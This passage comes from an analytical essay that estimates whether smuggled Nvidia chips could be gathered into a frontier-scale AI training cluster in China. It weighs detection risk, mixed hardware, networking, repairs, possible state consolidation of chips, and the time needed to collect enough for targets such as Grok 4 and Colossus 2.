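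| Colossus 2 | 8 | 43% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Colossus 2, if only half of each scheme's servers arrive | 16 | 19% | 1% | under 0.01% |

These numbers only illustrate how the risk adds up. The 25% comes from Epoch AI's detection rate, which is the share of smuggled computing capacity that becomes public, not the chance that a given scheme becomes public. A scheme worth billions of dollars is probably easier to find than an average one, so its risk could be well above 25%. But The Information's report of a network that moved 240,000 chips suggests that a very large operation can escape public notice for a long time.

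The schemes would not be independent either, because separate rings can share brokers, freight companies and suppliers, so one arrest can lead investigators to several of them. In the extreme case, where all eight are discovered together or not at all, the chance that they all escape is 75%, the same as for one. Shared contacts raise the chance of complete secrecy but also the chance of losing every route at once. The risk also changes over time. A failed plot to smuggle chips through Thailand, separate from the Supermicro case, became public in March 2026 and was the US government's fifth chip diversion case since the previous August, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026).

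Exposure often comes too late to matter to the buyer. Bloomberg reports that Supermicro audited Company-1 and paused its shipments in October 2024, after sales to the company had jumped. The shipments resumed, and Supermicro paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China that April and May. BIS requested a lasting hold several days after the August audit, about three months after the alleged shipments. That was ten months after Supermicro's first pause, and US agents had no way to take back servers already in China.

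A buyer could spread the risk across many small suppliers, but matching Colossus 2 would take more than 600 operations the size of Hao Global. If each had a 10% risk of being discovered, about 60 would come to light. The buyer could still receive most of the chips. Investigators already know that smuggling is widespread, and the exposed cases might not show them that the chips had a common destination. Hao Global's second customer was a logistics company, so even a seller who cooperates with prosecutors may not know who ends up with the chips.

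The site is harder to hide than the chips, because a cluster of this size needs close to a gigawatt of power and buildings that satellites can easily see. The owner could pass it off as an ordinary cloud data center, but that would keep only the chips secret.

### Making the machines work together

A large buyer of smuggled chips would end up with several types. Company-1's orders included H100s, H200s and B200s. Even the small Janford Realtor operation involved H100s, H200s and complete HP supercomputers, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Epoch AI counts only the 400 A100s from that operation.

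Mixed hardware is normal in a large data center. Colossus 1 combines three types of Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its capacity at 276,000 H100e. An operator can avoid most problems by giving each type of chip its own jobs.

Using chips of different speeds in one training run is harder, because they must all finish their work before each update to the model. If they all receive equal shares of the data, the faster chips finish early and sit idle. Suppose half of Company-1's 80,000 chips were B200s and all 80,000 were in one cluster. With equal shares, each B200 would do only as much work as an H100, so the cluster would perform like 80,000 H100s instead of 140,000. Repeating Grok 4's training would then take seven months instead of four.

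The owner would do better to use only the 40,000 B200s, which would finish in about five and a half months and leave the older Hoppers free for experiments. Engineers could instead use both and give the faster chips more data, which should recover much of the lost speed but would make the software more complicated.

Smugglers mostly deal in eight-chip servers, while the newest American clusters use racks of 72 chips. Chips in the same server or rack have much faster connections to each other than to chips outside it. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives a speed of 900 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's NVLink on an H100. A typical network link between servers carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. A cluster of eight-chip servers has to send more of its traffic over these slower links than a cluster of 72-chip racks does.

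Still, this is mainly a question of cost. IFP found that, as of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters consisted mainly of Hopper chips, which normally come eight to a server. It calculated that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster. The extra cost would be larger for a buyer paying gray-market prices, but a government or a large technology company could afford it.

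Networking the servers would be a large project. In the usual design, each GPU has its own link, so 10,000 eight-GPU servers need 80,000 links and several layers of switches. There appears to be no public account of anyone connecting smuggled servers on this scale. Chinese companies have some experience connecting their own chips. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips at less than half of NVLink's bandwidth. They noted in July 2025 that Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips.

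Meituan, a Chinese delivery and internet company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China leaves open whether the claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese engineers can already network tens of thousands of chips, and Nvidia hardware should be easier to work with because its software is more mature.

Repairs would be another difficulty, because Nvidia does not provide them for restricted products. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a cluster of 80,000 chips would be interrupted every 38 minutes.

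However, an owner could cover chip failures by setting aside several thousand spares. Even if every one of Meta's interruptions had destroyed a GPU, the loss would have been about 17% of the chips per year, or 14,000 out of 80,000. The real figure would be much lower, because a restart or a new cable fixes many faults.

Other parts may be harder to find. The Financial Times found Dell and Asus products on the gray market as well as Supermicro's, and each maker has its own boards, power supplies and fans. A buyer with all three brands would need separate stocks of parts and technicians who knew each design. These difficulties would lower utilization and lengthen a training run, but none clearly rules one out.

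### If the state gathered the chips

The best argument that illicit supply could fill a large cluster is that the Chinese government could direct chips already in the country to one laboratory, so no single buyer would have to collect them from smugglers. Hundreds of thousands are probably there already. The government could find them more easily than a foreign investigator could, because owning them is legal in China. According to Bloomberg, the Chinese parent of one official Nvidia partner has disclosed to Beijing that it bought Supermicro servers with banned chips.

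McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that training is easiest with all the chips in one place, and that DeepSeek and other Chinese labs would catch up much faster if China concentrated its computing power in a few locations. He was writing about legally exported H200s, but the reasoning applies equally to smuggled ones.

The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to complete two training runs if they all shared one fast network and ran at 35% utilization. The larger run uses 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough guess for mid-2026, which is five times Grok 4's total.

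| Chips in one cluster | H100e | Grok 4 | Guess for mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1, if half its servers arrived | 70,000 | 8 months | 39 months |
| Company-1, B200s only | 100,000 | 5.5 months | 28 months |
| Company-1, everything it ordered | 141,000 | 4 months | 20 months |
| Epoch AI's low estimate for all of China | 290,000 | 2 months | 9.5 months |
| Epoch AI's median for all of China | 660,000 | 25 days | 4 months |

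A state that controlled only Company-1's alleged output could therefore have matched the scale of 2025's largest published training run within a few months. With the whole national stock, it might have kept up with the frontier in 2026. Reserving Nvidia chips for training would help, and Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to do this and use Huawei chips for inference.

China also has at least one site of about the right size. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei reached 130,000 H100e in January 2026, nearly as much as Company-1's total orders. Constructing a new building would cause more delay, since those at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, according to Epoch AI.

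To gather smuggled chips into one cluster, the state would have to take them from people who are using them. Cloud companies would lose customers, and laboratories would have to stop their experiments. Officials would also need to find chips that dealers sold in small lots to companies with no reason to volunteer them. The more owners they approached, the more people would know about the project. Officials could instead order cloud providers to reserve computing time for one laboratory and leave the servers where they are, but the training run would then depend on slow connections between sites.

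There is little sign that any of this has happened. Moonshot reportedly had to combine capacity from at least two cloud providers to get a few thousand Blackwells, which would be strange if the government were directing scarce chips to its best labs. Blablová and Rahman likewise expected dozens of developers to share Huawei's chips. They calculated that the chips Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations in a year, enough for 20 runs the size of Grok 4's, but they doubted that these chips would produce a leading model, partly because of this sharing.

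A government that wanted one very large cluster would also have easier options than collecting smuggled chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, more than its median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025, and the state could send those chips to one site without brokers. Huawei's Ascend chips are harder to use, but they would be new, come in matching sets, and have support from Huawei's engineers.

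### Three sizes of target

Whether illicit supply is enough depends on the project's size. The next table uses Epoch AI's median estimates and counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Target | H100e | Share of all chips smuggled by end of 2025 | Time to collect, taking everything | Time to collect, taking a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Blackwells | 12,500 | 2% | 10 days | 3 months |
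| Grok 4 in 90 days | 186,000 | 28% | 5 months | 4 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 168% | 2.3 years | 23 years |

A training run on 5,000 Blackwells is easily feasible. One large dealer could supply the chips, and the cluster would use about 11 MW, which is close to the smallest that satellite images can reliably reveal. Chinese laboratories have probably trained models on about this many Blackwells, though they may have rented the chips abroad.

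A cluster that could train Grok 4 in 90 days would take more than a quarter of all the chips smuggled over two years. A buyer who could wait longer would need far fewer. With a tenth of the smuggled supply, the buyer could collect the equivalent of 46,000 H100s in about a year and train the model in another year. But if the computation used to train frontier models kept growing fivefold per year, the leaders would by then be using 25 times as much as this model had. A state could move faster by gathering chips already in the country. This is technically plausible, but there is no public evidence that anyone has tried it.

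By the median estimate, all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would fall more than 450,000 H100e short of a cluster the size of Colossus 2. To make up the difference, smuggling would have had to continue at the 2025 rate through nearly all of 2026, with every chip going to the same owner and still working. Smugglers may well have brought in that many chips, but one owner is very unlikely to have them all, and even less likely to have them all without anyone noticing.
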